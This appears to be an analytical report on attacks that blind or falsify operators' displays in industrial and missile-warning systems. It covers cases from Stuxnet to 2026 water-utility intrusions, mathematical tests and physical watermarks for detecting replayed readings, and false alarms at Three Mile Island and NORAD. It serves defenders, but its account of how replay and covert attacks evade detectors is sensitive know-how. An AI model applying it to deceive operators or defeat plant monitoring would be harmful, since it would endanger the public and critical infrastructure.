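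Publicity also seems to be the main aim of several pro-Russian groups. *Review of the July 2026 Cyberattacks Against U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2026), by the security company LevelBlue, describes one called Z-Pentest, which usually breaks into exposed control screens and publishes pictures of them. On 23 July 2026, somebody interfered with the drinking-water station in Saint-Noël, a small town in Quebec. The station's operator noticed within about half an hour and restored normal operation. Z-Pentest claimed the attack and posted a video. The same day, another group said it had got into a water system in Ontario and that the pumps there were failing to start, but nobody has confirmed that the screen in its pictures was live.

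Other attackers do not try to hide the damage. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers tampered with refrigeration at about 700 sites in France in October 2026, and that a second wave hit shops in several other countries on 2 November. Nobody has claimed responsibility. Freezers at a shop in Stockholm reached 50°C, according to Move the Needle's *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (2026), and in Ireland one chain's monitoring systems raised the alarm and staff took the food off the shelves. The attackers could change temperatures but, at least in the Irish shops, did not tamper with the instruments that would reveal the change. They may not have needed to, since they struck at about two in the morning and stock can spoil before anyone arrives to check the temperature.

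### Blank screens and lost controllers

Attackers more often block operators' view of a system than fake it, and blocking it is much easier. They may only need to change a password, whereas to fake the view convincingly they have to know what normal operation looks like, including its small fluctuations, and keep up the false display for as long as the damage takes.

In the last week of July 2026, attackers left operators at American water utilities unable to see or control some of their equipment. LevelBlue, citing the FBI, says the attackers did this by reaching PLCs over the internet and changing their network addresses and passwords. More than 30 community water systems in Minnesota were among the targets, and utilities in at least seven states reported incidents. Some lost water pressure or had flooding. The town of Braham lost the controls of its well and treatment plant and relied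 temporarily on the water in its tower. Elsewhere, staff switched to manual operation and kept the water running.

These operators knew at once that they had lost contact, and had reason to check the pumps in person. The authorities had not attributed the Minnesota attacks to anyone by early August. LevelBlue considers Iranian involvement only a credible hypothesis, partly because the attackers targeted different controller models from those in the known Iranian campaign.

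The attack on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 followed a similar pattern. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, reported a month later that the attackers had struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. At the farms, they damaged the equipment that links each site to the grid company, so the company's screens lost their data. The turbines and panels kept producing electricity, whereas at Natanz the displays looked normal while the centrifuges were being damaged. Software designed to destroy data also reached computers at the heat and power plant, but the plant's security software blocked it.

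An operator who loses his view of a wind farm cannot tell whether it is still running. A blank screen can also mislead him if he assumes the worst and acts on that assumption.

### Safeguards that fail silently

Some attackers have hidden the fact that a protective system no longer works, rather than any damage. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so the screens can show the plant's condition accurately while operators still think it is safer than it is.

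The second attack on Ukraine's grid may have been meant to hide damage from its operators. On 17 December 2016, Industroyer, malware that could misreport the state of protective relays, opened the breakers at a transmission substation outside Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's power for roughly an hour. It also wiped control computers. For some time the attack looked like a modest repeat of the one in 2015. In 2019 Joe Slowik, an analyst at the industrial-security company Dragos, argued that the blackout was only the first step, because the malware had also tried to disable the relays. In his account, operators without working screens would have hurried to restore power by hand, and nothing would have stopped any dangerous current that followed from wrecking equipment.

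That part of the attack failed because of mistakes in the code, so Slowik's account is based on what the malware was designed to do. If he is right, the attackers tried to combine a visible blackout with a hidden fault in the protection. The operators' response to the blackout would then have made the hidden fault dangerous.

Triton, malware discovered in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, targeted the plant's safety system. This is a separate set of controllers that shuts the plant down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The attackers gained enough access to load their own code onto it. FireEye, the security company that investigated, reported that some of the safety controllers then detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and shut the plant down, which led the owner to look for the cause.

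In the Triton attack, the operators saw an unexplained shutdown rather than false readings. Triton counts as a deception only because, without their mistake, the attackers could have left in place a safety system that appeared to be protecting the plant when it was not. The malware could also hide evidence of the attack by overwriting the malicious program with meaningless data if a controller failed and did not recover. FireEye thought the attackers were probably working towards physical damage, but the shutdown came first, so nobody knows what they would have done with the operators' screens.

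At Natanz, the overpressure code would have used the same recording to deceive both the operators and the automatic protection. Triton's makers targeted only the automatic protection. That might be enough to allow damage in a plant where people rely on the safety system to catch what they miss.

### False values in the heating and water supply

Two recent cases do involve false values. In January 2024, during freezing weather, an attack on a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days. Dragos linked the attack to FrostyGoop, malware that can send commands to heating controllers. It reported that year that the attackers had made the controllers give inaccurate measurements. Its information about the incident came from a Ukrainian government cybersecurity centre.

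The report of false measurements therefore has a basis, but the measurements do not seem to have been meant to reassure anyone. According to Dragos, they made the heating system operate incorrectly, which cut off the heat. Similarly, a thermostat with a falsely high reading will turn the heating down whether or not anyone is looking at it. The attackers also replaced the controllers' built-in software with an older version that lacked monitoring functions, so the company lost some of its ability to monitor the system. False readings would not have hidden the outage for long, because people in hundreds of buildings were cold.

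The American evidence resembles Natanz more closely. On 7 April 2026 seven agencies published a joint warning, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and they expanded it on 22 July. They said a group linked to Iran had been breaking into internet-accessible PLCs at water, energy and government sites since at least March. The intruders copied the project file, which holds the controller's program, and changed or deleted parts of it. They also manipulated the data on operators' screens. In the update, the agencies added that the changes disabled critical alarms and shutdown routines, "allowing systems to enter unsafe conditions without notifying operators of the anomalies".

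At one site the intruders loaded a program that kept the equipment's ordinary functions and added instructions that overrode its safe operating limits. LevelBlue describes this as preserving the appearance of normal operation. The advisory says only that the program retained the logic for downstream functions, so the equipment went on doing its job. This would help the change go unnoticed, but it is different from showing an operator false numbers.

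Among these cases, the agencies' account of altered displays is the most direct official report of a false-display attack on American infrastructure. In describing the impact, the agencies give no example of an altered figure, so it is unclear whether the screens showed plausible normal values or nonsense that any operator would have recognised. Nor do they describe intruders altering a display and disabling an alarm at the same site while something harmful was under way. They say victims suffered disruption and financial loss "in a few cases".

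The theft of the project files is worrying because a controller's program can reveal what the equipment does, which limits its engineers have set and what triggers an alarm. An attacker needs that sort of knowledge to make a false display convincing.

Later research suggests that the attackers changed their methods. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises a 30 November report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 attributes the campaign to CyberAv3ngers and says the group moved from putting slogans on screens in 2023 to rewriting control programs and faking the values that operators see. The group had spent 18 months assembling servers and ordinary engineering software for several makes of controller. ThreatRoundup raises the concern that a small utility's pumps or chemical dosing could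 change while the screens still look normal, but Unit 42 does not say that any water became unsafe. Geller's *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (2026) reported on 4 December that researchers now consider the group a larger concern.

If that account is right, the same group took less than three years to move from announcing its attacks to disguising them, and did so without Stuxnet's resources. Siemens found no evidence that the intruders had used unknown flaws in its industrial products. The controllers were on the open internet, and the intruders connected to them with the manufacturers' software.

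### How common is concealment?

Stuxnet is not typical of industrial sabotage. Apart from Stuxnet and fast16, investigators reported false values in only two of the main cases above, the heating failure in Lviv and the Iran-linked intrusions of 2026. In most of the others, the attackers cut off the operators' view, let them watch what was happening, or put a slogan on the screen. These well-known cases are not a random sample, and a longer list would give a different fraction.

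Full concealment is rarer still. A harmful process must be under way while a display shows normal conditions, and an operator must look at the display and be reassured. On the public evidence, none of these cases clearly meets all three conditions. Stuxnet's rotor-speed attack comes closest, but nobody has established that anyone at Natanz was watching the speed. In the 2026 intrusions, the agencies confirm that displays were altered and alarms did not sound, but they do not show what an operator saw and believed.

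Successfully concealed attacks do not get into the public record. A blackout is in the news within the hour, but a hidden attack may go down in the maintenance log as a bad bearing. Suppose investigators have found two concealed attacks. If half of all such attacks come to light, there have been about four. If only one in twenty does, there have been about forty. Investigators cannot tell from the public record which figure is closer to the truth.

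fast16 gives the reply real force. Its parts carry dates from June to August 2005. Somebody uploaded a copy to a public malware-scanning service in October 2017, and a SentinelOne researcher found it in 2019 but could not decipher it for years. He and a colleague finally did so with the help of AI, according to Zero Day. Even then almost none of the service's antivirus engines flagged it. The researchers had a lucky hint from the leaked NSA list, just as the analysts of Stuxnet profited from its makers' decision to let later versions spread. SentinelOne suspects that other important samples are sitting unrecognised in old collections. With AI to help read them, the count of concealed attacks could rise without a single new attack.

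But the argument does not justify assuming an arbitrarily large number of hidden operations. Many kinds of harm are impossible to hide, whatever the screens show, because people notice when their lights go out or their radiators go cold. Concealment suits slow damage that looks like ordinary failure in a place where failure is common, and Natanz was unusually suitable. Concealment is also expensive. Langner estimates that hiding Stuxnet took well over half of its development cost, which suggests why an attacker who only wants to stop a water pump would not try. And the difficulty of counting hidden operations is not evidence that attackers who want publicity also run them.

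The known cases are a fair guide to criminals, activists and states that want quick disruption, but a poor guide to a state that has years to prepare, one target of great value and a strong reason to stay hidden. The two most elaborate known deceptions, Stuxnet and fast16, appear to come from such states, and both were aimed at nuclear work. A government that wanted to deceive another country's missile-warning crew would belong to this small group.

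The table sorts the cases by what people saw, with the nearest of MITRE's three categories.

| Operation | What people saw | Nearest category | Did it hide the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast16, about 2005 | Simulation results with false figures | Manipulation of view | By design; no known victim |
| Stuxnet, from 2007 | Normal pressure or speed | Manipulation of view | By design; unclear who was watching |
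| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | A cursor opening breakers, then dead computers | Loss of view | No |
| Ukraine's grid, 2016 | A blackout and wiped computers | Loss of view | Not the blackout; perhaps the attempt on the relays |
| Triton, 2017 | An unexplained shutdown | None | It hid the tampering until controllers failed |
| CyberAv3ngers, 2023 | A political slogan | Loss of view | No |
| Heating in Lviv, 2024 | Inaccurate measurements and reduced monitoring | Manipulation and loss of view | Not from residents |
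| Polish energy sites, 2025 | No data from wind and solar farms | Loss of view | No; production continued |
| Iran-linked PLC intrusions, 2026 | Altered values and silent alarms | Manipulation of view | Probably in part; few details are public |
| US water utilities, July 2026 | Controllers that no longer responded | Loss of view | No |
| European supermarkets, 2026 | Warm freezers and, in Ireland, working alarms | None | No |

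## When can a false display be detected from the data alone?

Investigators exposed Stuxnet and fast16 by reading malicious code that happened to reach them. Operators can't count on that, so engineers have looked for ways to test the readings themselves. These tests catch crude fakes but usually miss a good recording of a steady plant, unless the operators also add a small secret signal to their commands and check that the readings respond to it. Plant operators can do this because they control what is being measured, but missile-warning crews have no such control.

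### Predicting the next reading

The standard test compares each reading with a prediction. A program predicts the next reading from a mathematical model of the plant, an estimate of the plant's current state, and the latest command. The residual is the difference between the predicted and actual readings. Noise makes some difference inevitable, so the program squares each residual, divides it by the variance (the average squared size) of residuals in a healthy plant, and adds up the results over a window of recent readings. If the total passes a threshold, the program raises an alarm. Engineers call this a chi-squared detector, after the statistical distribution that the total follows when nothing is wrong.

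Take a plant with a single quantity to control, say a gas pressure, measured as its distance from the set point. Let x[k] be the true distance at step k, u[k] the command and y[k] the reading:

x[k+1] = A·x[k] + B·u[k] + w[k]

y[k] = C·x[k] + v[k]

A is the share of a deviation that persists to the next step, B is the effect of one unit of command, and C is the sensor's scale. The term w is the random disturbance in the plant, and v is the random error in the sensor. In the simplest case, A, B and C all equal 1, and w and v each have a variance of 1.

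The software's reactions depend on two more numbers, the estimator gain K and the control gain L. K is the share of each residual that the program uses to correct its estimate, and L turns the corrected estimate into a command. Engineers usually choose L to keep both deviations and commands small, here by minimising the average squared deviation plus the average squared command. For this plant, the variance P of the prediction error satisfies P² = P + 1, so P is 1.618 and K = P/(P + 1) = 0.618. The control calculation has the same form and gives L = −0.618. When a reading differs from the program's prediction, the program moves its estimate about 62 per cent of the way towards the reading, then orders a push that cancels about 62 per cent of the estimated deviation.

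The residuals have a variance of P + 1, or 2.618. The test adds up r²/2.618 over a window of 50 readings, where r is the residual. In a healthy plant, each reading adds 1 on average, so the total averages 50. Chance alone takes the total above 67.5 in 5 per cent of windows, so a threshold of 67.5 gives a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. With a reading every five seconds, as in NIST's example of a SCADA server, a plant would go through about 346 separate windows a day and get about 17 false alarms.

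This alarm will catch an intruder who invents wildly varying numbers but may miss one who freezes the display. In the example, a reading stuck one unit away from the set point produces a total of about 10 over 50 readings, far below the threshold. A second alarm for totals below about 35 would catch the frozen reading, because live data rarely produce a total that low. The second alarm works only where live readings fluctuate, so it would not have caught a frozen rotor speed at Natanz.

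### Why a recording passes

A recording of real data fluctuates by the right amount. In 2009 the control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli worked out when replaying such a recording would defeat the test. In *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks*, an abstract for a talk on the work, Sinopoli compared the attack to intruders recording and replaying security videos.

The attacker in their analysis can read and replace every sensor reading and can send harmful commands to the plant. He needs a long recording of normal operation, but no model of the plant. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey of the research that followed, explain that the outcome depends on one expression:

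(A + BL)(I − KC)

For a plant with several variables, the letters stand for matrices and I is the matrix equivalent of 1. The expression is stable if repeatedly multiplying any starting value by it shrinks that value towards zero. If it is stable, the alarm rate during a replay settles at the ordinary false-alarm rate. If it is unstable, detection becomes certain in the long run.

This happens because the software's behaviour depends only on its starting estimate and the readings it receives. During the playback it receives the same readings as during the recording, so only its starting estimate is different. Each correction towards a reading multiplies that difference by I − KC, and the next prediction, which includes the command based on the estimate, multiplies it by A + BL. In the example both factors are 0.382, so each full step multiplies the difference by 0.146. A difference of 10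 falls to 1.46, then 0.21, then 0.03. From then on, the software makes the same predictions as it did during the recording, so the residuals are the same and look normal again.

Good engineering therefore helps the attacker, because an estimator that quickly corrects its errors and a controller that steadies the plant both shrink the difference. In a one-variable plant with gains chosen in the standard way, the condition always holds, because A + BL lies between −1 and 1 and I − KC lies between 0 and 1. With several variables, two stable matrices can have an unstable product, so a replay would be detectable in some larger plants without extra help.

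The result assumes a linear plant, in which doubling an input doubles its effect. Real plants are rarely linear, but Chen, Cecilia and colleagues (2026) found in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* that residuals alone may also fail to reveal a replay in nonlinear plants.

A short loop such as Stuxnet's is easier to detect. A program could find the copies by comparing current readings with earlier ones, at least until attackers learned to disguise the copies by adding a little noise.

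### A secret signal in the commands

Replay works because the commands depend only on the readings, so old readings lead to old commands and everything fits. Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random number to each command and keeping it secret. This is physical watermarking. The command becomes

u[k] = L·x̂[k] + e[k]

where x̂ is the corrected estimate and e is the watermark, a fresh random number with a mean of zero and a variance of q.

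Suppose e is 0.8. The model then predicts that the next reading will be 0.8 higher than it would otherwise have been. In a live plant it will be, give or take the noise. A recording instead contains the response to whatever random number the software added when the attacker made it. The residual grows for two reasons: the recording lacks the response to the new number, and it contains a response to the old one that the model did not predict. If a stands for (A + BL)(I − KC), the one-variable version of the result in the survey is

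average increase per reading = 2C²B²q / [(1 − a²) × 2.618]

where 2.618 is the normal variance of the residuals. With q = 0.5 the increase is 0.39. The average during a replay rises from 1 to 1.39 per reading, and from 50 to about 69.5 over 50 readings, just above the threshold of 67.5.

The watermark also disturbs the plant even when no one is attacking. In the example it adds 2.618 × q, or 1.309, to a control cost of 2.236, an increase of 58.5 per cent. By the same formulas, a weaker watermark, with a smaller q, adds less to the control cost but makes an attack harder to detect.

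| Watermark variance (q) | Increase in control cost | Average total over 50 readings during a replay | Approximate chance of an alarm per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 11.7% | 53.9 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 69.5 | 53% |
| 1 | 117% | 89.0 | 90% |

When q is 0.5, the alarm sounds in only about half the windows, even though the average is above the threshold. Lengthening the window to 200 readings, with the same false-alarm rate, raises the chance of an alarm to about 95 per cent, but at one reading every five seconds this takes nearly 17 minutes. The disturbance the watermark adds may matter less than its percentages suggest, because they are relative to the plant's ordinary jitter. If that jitter is tiny, a watermark of similar size has little effect on the pressure.

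The test above also wastes information, because it uses only the size of the residuals although the defenders know every random number they added. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential detection of Replay attacks*, use the watermark and the residuals together. In normal operation the two are unrelated, because the model's predictions already include the watermark's effect. During a replay they move in opposite directions, because when the watermark should raise the reading but the recording does not rise, the residual is negative. The method keeps a running total of the evidence for an attack, never lets it fall below zero, and raises an alarm when it passes a limit.

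Suppose the plant in the example uses a watermark with q = 0.5, takes a reading every five seconds and allows one false alarm a day. This method would then take an average of about 94 readings, or eight minutes, to detect a replay, according to the approximation in that paper. A running total based only on the size of the residuals would take about 321 readings, or 27 minutes.

Other designs try to limit the noise that watermarking adds. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022), in *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, add the watermark only once the estimated probability of an attack passes a first threshold, and raise the alarm at a higher one. Operators may not need to add any noise where it already disturbs the channels that carry commands and readings. *Secure networked control systems against replay attacks without injecting authentication noise* (2015) describes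 how to look for replays in the frequency content of the signals instead.

Operators can also mark the sensor readings instead of the commands. This leaves the plant undisturbed, because the mark is removed before the controller uses the readings. But the method may fail if an intruder changes the data before it is marked. Langner suspects that the attackers falsified the calibration of pressure sensors at Natanz. If they did, the wrong readings would still have carried a valid mark under this method.

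### What a watermark can guarantee

In *Dynamic Watermarking*, Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016) asked how much any group of malicious sensors could distort their measurements without being detected, whether by replay or by other means. In their worst case, every sensor is malicious and the sensors work together. The actuators, the devices that drive valves and motors, have no measurements of their own and add secret random signals to their commands. Satchidanandan and Kumar proved that, under certain conditions, sensors that stay undetected can add only distortion whose square averages to zero over an unlimited time.

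In the simplest version, the actuator takes each reported change and subtracts the part that the plant's dynamics and the planned command explain. It then averages the square of the remainder in two ways, once with the watermark's effect also subtracted before squaring and once with that effect left in. Suppose the plant in the example has an error-free sensor and a watermark with q = 0.5. With genuine data, the average is 1 with the watermark's effect removed and 1.5 with it left in. With a replay, the averages are 2 and 1.5. A forger could bring the 2 down to 1 by inventing less variable data, but the other average would then fall from 1.5 to 0.5.

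A guarantee that applies only over unlimited time does not rule out a brief distortion. Suppose a sensor shifts its reports by four units once and afterwards reports every change correctly. That single distorted step adds nothing to a long-run average, but in the example plant, where deviations persist, every later reading is still wrong by four units. The shift also adds only about 7 to the usual total of 50 in the chi-squared test, so that test would often miss it too. Satchidanandan and Kumar do, however, describe tests for a limited time, with a bound on the delay and a controlled rate of false alarms.

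The proof also assumes that the plant is linear, that the defenders know its dynamics, that the actuators act as commanded, and that a secure network delivers each sensor's messages unaltered. Stuxnet's overpressure code would have violated the assumption about actuators because it blocked commands to the valves.

### Tests on machines in 2026

Recent work has moved beyond simple linear plants. In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2026) trained a program by trial and error to keep the watermark weak in normal operation and strengthen it when the readings look suspicious. They tried it on a software emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller. Halfway through each run of 1,200 steps, the simulated attacker began replaying old measurements and reversed the commands to the machine. The program's estimated probability of an attack reached at least 95 per cent within 15 steps. On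 a real stepper motor, it reached 100 per cent within five samples.

The team also trained a version only to save energy, which took 34 steps on average to raise its first alarm, compared with about one step for the full version. Another version, trained only for detection, raised the alarm immediately but used about 130 times as much watermark energy and disturbed the machine's movement about 100 times as much.

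Detection is fast in these results, but the attacker makes little use of his ability to intercept the commands. He plays back old measurements without trying to include the system's response to the current watermark.

*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to camera images in November. In the paper's simulation, a robot arm has to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm. A neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list should change after each watermarked command, and replayed video doesn't match that prediction.

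If the evidence persists, a supervising program brings the arm to a smooth stop, using measurements of the arm's position and speed that the design assumes are trustworthy. The safe response therefore needs a source of information that the attacker has not compromised. The design also assumes that the attacker cannot observe the secret signal.

### Attackers who can work out the right response

A watermark can expose a false display even when the attacker knows how the plant works. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and Sinopoli, 2017) considers an insider who runs a simulated copy of the plant and sends its readings to the control room. If there is no watermark, these readings escape detection under the same stability condition as a replay. A watermark exposes them as long as the insider cannot read the commands,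 because his simulation responds to different random numbers than the real plant does.

Their test multiplies each reading by the change that the watermark alone should have caused in it. The result is positive on average for readings from a live plant and averages zero for data unrelated to the watermark. The test can also help to tell sabotage from breakdown, because a worn machine may behave oddly and still respond to the watermark, whereas a recording does not. At Natanz, where staff had good reason to blame bad parts, such a test could have led them to suspect the data instead.

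An attacker who can read the commands is much harder to catch, because he can calculate the plant's response and put it into his fake readings. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Rubio-Hernán and colleagues showed that early watermarking schemes fail against adversaries who use knowledge of the physical plant as well as access to its network.

Stuxnet's overpressure code could read the commands, but it played back a fixed recording. A strong enough watermark would therefore probably have exposed it, provided the detector ran somewhere the code could not interfere with it. To get past the watermark, Stuxnet's makers would have needed a model fast enough to predict, during the attack, how the gas pressure would respond to each small valve movement.

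Other attacks leave the watermark in place. Suppose an attacker recalibrates the pressure sensor in the example so that it reads four units too low. The controller responds by holding the true pressure four units too high. The readings still come from the live plant, so every secret push shows up in them at full size.

If the attacker can change both the commands and the readings, he can remove all evidence of the attack from the data. For example, if he adds 3 to every command, the true pressure drifts from its correct value by 3, then 6, then 9 units, and he subtracts 3, 6 and 9 from the readings. Control engineers call this a covert attack. If his model of the plant is exact, the control room receives the same numbers it would have received without the attack, including the watermark. No statistical test on those numbers can detect the attack, however long the attack lasts.

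The defence then has to limit what the attacker can reach. Weerakkody and colleagues suggest encrypting the readings so that an intruder on the network can send fakes but cannot read or adjust the genuine data. That doesn't help if he has already taken over the sensor. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) proposes scrambling the signals between the control centre and the plant, and assumes that the attacker knows how the scheme works. The scheme prevents covert attacks under certain conditions, but it needs one secure channel for commands and two for readings, so even a sophisticated test of the data depends on some channels that the intruder does not control.

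### Watching something that you cannot control

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, begin with a process that sensors only observe:

x[k+1] = A·x[k] + w[k]

The model has no command term, and once the process is steady, replayed readings have exactly the same statistics as live ones. Detecting a replay requires adding an input through which a watermark can act on the process. The formula for the worked example also shows this. If B is zero, meaning that commands have no effect, no watermark, however strong, increases the test statistic.

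This is the situation of a missile-warning crew, which cannot nudge another country's missiles and look for a response.

Software can still catch some false missile tracks by checking them against physics, which largely determines a missile's path after its engine stops. This would expose a clumsy fake, but an intruder who knows the same physics can calculate a convincing track. The check also can't determine whether there should be a track at all.

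The crew's organisation can, however, send secret test signals through its own equipment. If technicians feed artificial launches into a ground station at random times and the results appear correctly in a protected part of the warning computers, that is good evidence that the software in between is processing live input. The test doesn't check the satellite, because it covers only the steps after the point where the signal enters.

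Tests with artificial launches would work best against an intruder who is hiding real ones. If he replaced the incoming data with a recording of a quiet day, the artificial launches would be missing. If he deleted only launches, he would delete the artificial ones too, unless he could tell them apart. The artificial launches would therefore have to look real to the software, and the people on duty would need a reliable way of knowing that they were not. At a plant, a watermark makes the process less steady. In a warning system, the drawbacks would include the risk that somebody mistakes a test for an attack.

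The tests are much weaker against fabrication. An intruder who adds a false launch to otherwise genuine data leaves every test signal intact, just as the recalibrated pressure sensor leaves the watermark intact. The equipment could pass all its tests while the screen showed missiles that did not exist.

A country can also create real events for its sensors to detect, for example by launching its own rocket at a secret time. This tests the satellite as well as the computers, but it doesn't show whether an adversary has launched.

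Radar comes closest to an exception, because it sends out a signal and receives the echo. If the operators vary the pulses in a secret way, an old recording will not match the new pulses, and a matching echo is evidence that a real object reflected them. Infrared satellites only receive, so their data cannot be checked this way. Even for radar, the check covers the data only until software turns echoes into tracks. An intruder who inserts a false track after that point does not have to match the pulses.

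## How have operators found out that their displays were wrong?

Operators have mostly found out by comparing the display with something else. The best-documented cases involved no attacker. The causes were a badly designed indicator light, a test that appeared on live screens, a faulty chip, and a satellite system that reported missile launches when there were none. Missile-warning crews rejected the false alarms within minutes because other evidence contradicted them. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station took more than two hours to stop a leak that an indicator had led them to rule out.

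### Three Mile Island's valve light

Early on 28 March 1979, a problem with the water supply to a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, raised the pressure in its cooling system. A relief valve opened, as designed. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water kept escaping.

The control room had a light for this valve. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the official inquiry published that October, the light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. No sensor on the valve fed the light, so it could not show whether the command had worked, and testing the light would have shown only that it worked as designed.

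The Kemeny Commission found that the plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open about a year before the accident. Because of the light, the operators thought they knew the valve's position, which they would otherwise have had to work out from other evidence.

BTW Media lists several other signs of an open valve: a drain pipe that was hotter than normal, rising radiation in the containment building, water filling the sump there, and falling pressure in the cooling system. But the operators could explain some of them in other ways. For example, a valve had been leaking into that drain pipe for weeks, so they were used to it being hot.

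An accurate reading also misled them. The gauge on the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling system, showed a high water level. The operators concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. But water in the reactor was boiling, and the steam was pushing water up into the tank. The Kemeny Commission found that the operators had never been specifically trained in the dangers of this condition, although the plant's owner believed it had occurred in an incident a year earlier.

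After two hours and 22 minutes, the operators closed a second valve on the same line, which stopped the leak. One of them, Edward Frederick, testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, but also that the crew could think of nothing else to try. So it is unclear whether anyone had worked out beforehand that the light was misleading.

Closing the second valve was a good test of the light, whether or not anyone meant it as one. If the relief valve had been shut, as the light suggested, closing another valve behind it would have changed nothing, but the pressure began to recover. A watermark tests a display in much the same way. The operators could easily have closed the second valve in the first few minutes, but only if they had doubted the light. By the time they closed it, the core was badly damaged, and about half of it melted.

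Other investigations blamed operator error. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept this as the fundamental cause and examined what had confused them.

### A test attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass missile attack on North America. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos prepared for President Carter, gives an official account. In the longest memo, Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported that the screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The National Security Archive, a Washington research organisation that publishes declassified documents, puts the total number of missiles at 1,400.

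NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation appeared on the live displays although nobody had launched anything. The system then automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as its designers intended.

The simulation imitated a real attack, and Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell from the display that it was spurious. They found out from the sensors, because the early-warning satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no missiles. The crews also knew that the satellites, their data links and the radars were working normally, which mattered because a failed sensor would also have shown nothing.

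Officers at two other command centres noticed inconsistencies in less than a minute. One was the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and the other was at the Pentagon. Both centres were receiving the false attack from NORAD, but they also received some data directly from the sensors, on lines that bypassed NORAD's computers. Without those lines, comparing screens with each other would have seemed to confirm the attack. The control room at Natanz had no independent channel of this kind.

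According to Brown, an emergency conference of senior officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, and says the test data flowed for three. The figures may differ because the foundation counts until NORAD declared itself confident that no attack was under way. Eight minutes is about half the flight time of a missile launched from a submarine near the coast.

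*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that ten fighters had already taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Brown assured Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft, and he thought the incident reflected well on the people involved and on the system's redundancy. But Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency about handling them" disturbed him.

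The crews established within minutes that the display was false, but specialists with full access to the equipment could not establish exactly why. General Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, wrote after four months of tests that the investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). Newspapers reported with more certainty that somebody had loaded the wrong tape.

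The best-known story about the false alarm of 9 November 1979 may be about the one on 3 June 1980 instead. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning from his military assistant, William Odom. Odom reported about 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say 2,200. He called a third time, a minute before Brzezinski meant to wake the president, to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to the November alarm, but the June alarm fits the details better because it began in the middle of the night and produced numbers very close to 2,200. The Archive also quotes Odom as saying of the June conference call, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

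Keeping test data off the live system proved difficult. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more lapses the following March. On 5 March, the computer at a new radar site, not yet in service, treated a simulated missile as a real one. The next day, someone at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position, perhaps on a mistaken order, and test data went out as real. A general was supervising both tests. Everyone involved in the second had received 72 hours' notice and had warning lights and an open voice line during the test. They recognised the error at once, and no forces reacted.

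Anyone who wanted to check a warning system with artificial launches would need similar precautions. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, says NORAD moved its software tests to a separate facility that cost $16 million to set up.

### Missile counts that kept changing

In the early hours of 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Senators Hart and Goldwater describe what followed in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), as does *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from Brown to Carter.

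| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 seconds | SAC's screen shows more missiles, and the count soon reaches 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen begins to show 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by early-warning radars |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have supposedly landed |
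| 32 minutes | The emergency conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

The cause was a fault in a routine check of the communication lines. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the equipment that prepared the messages changed some of the zeros to 2s at random, so that 000 could become 002 or 200.

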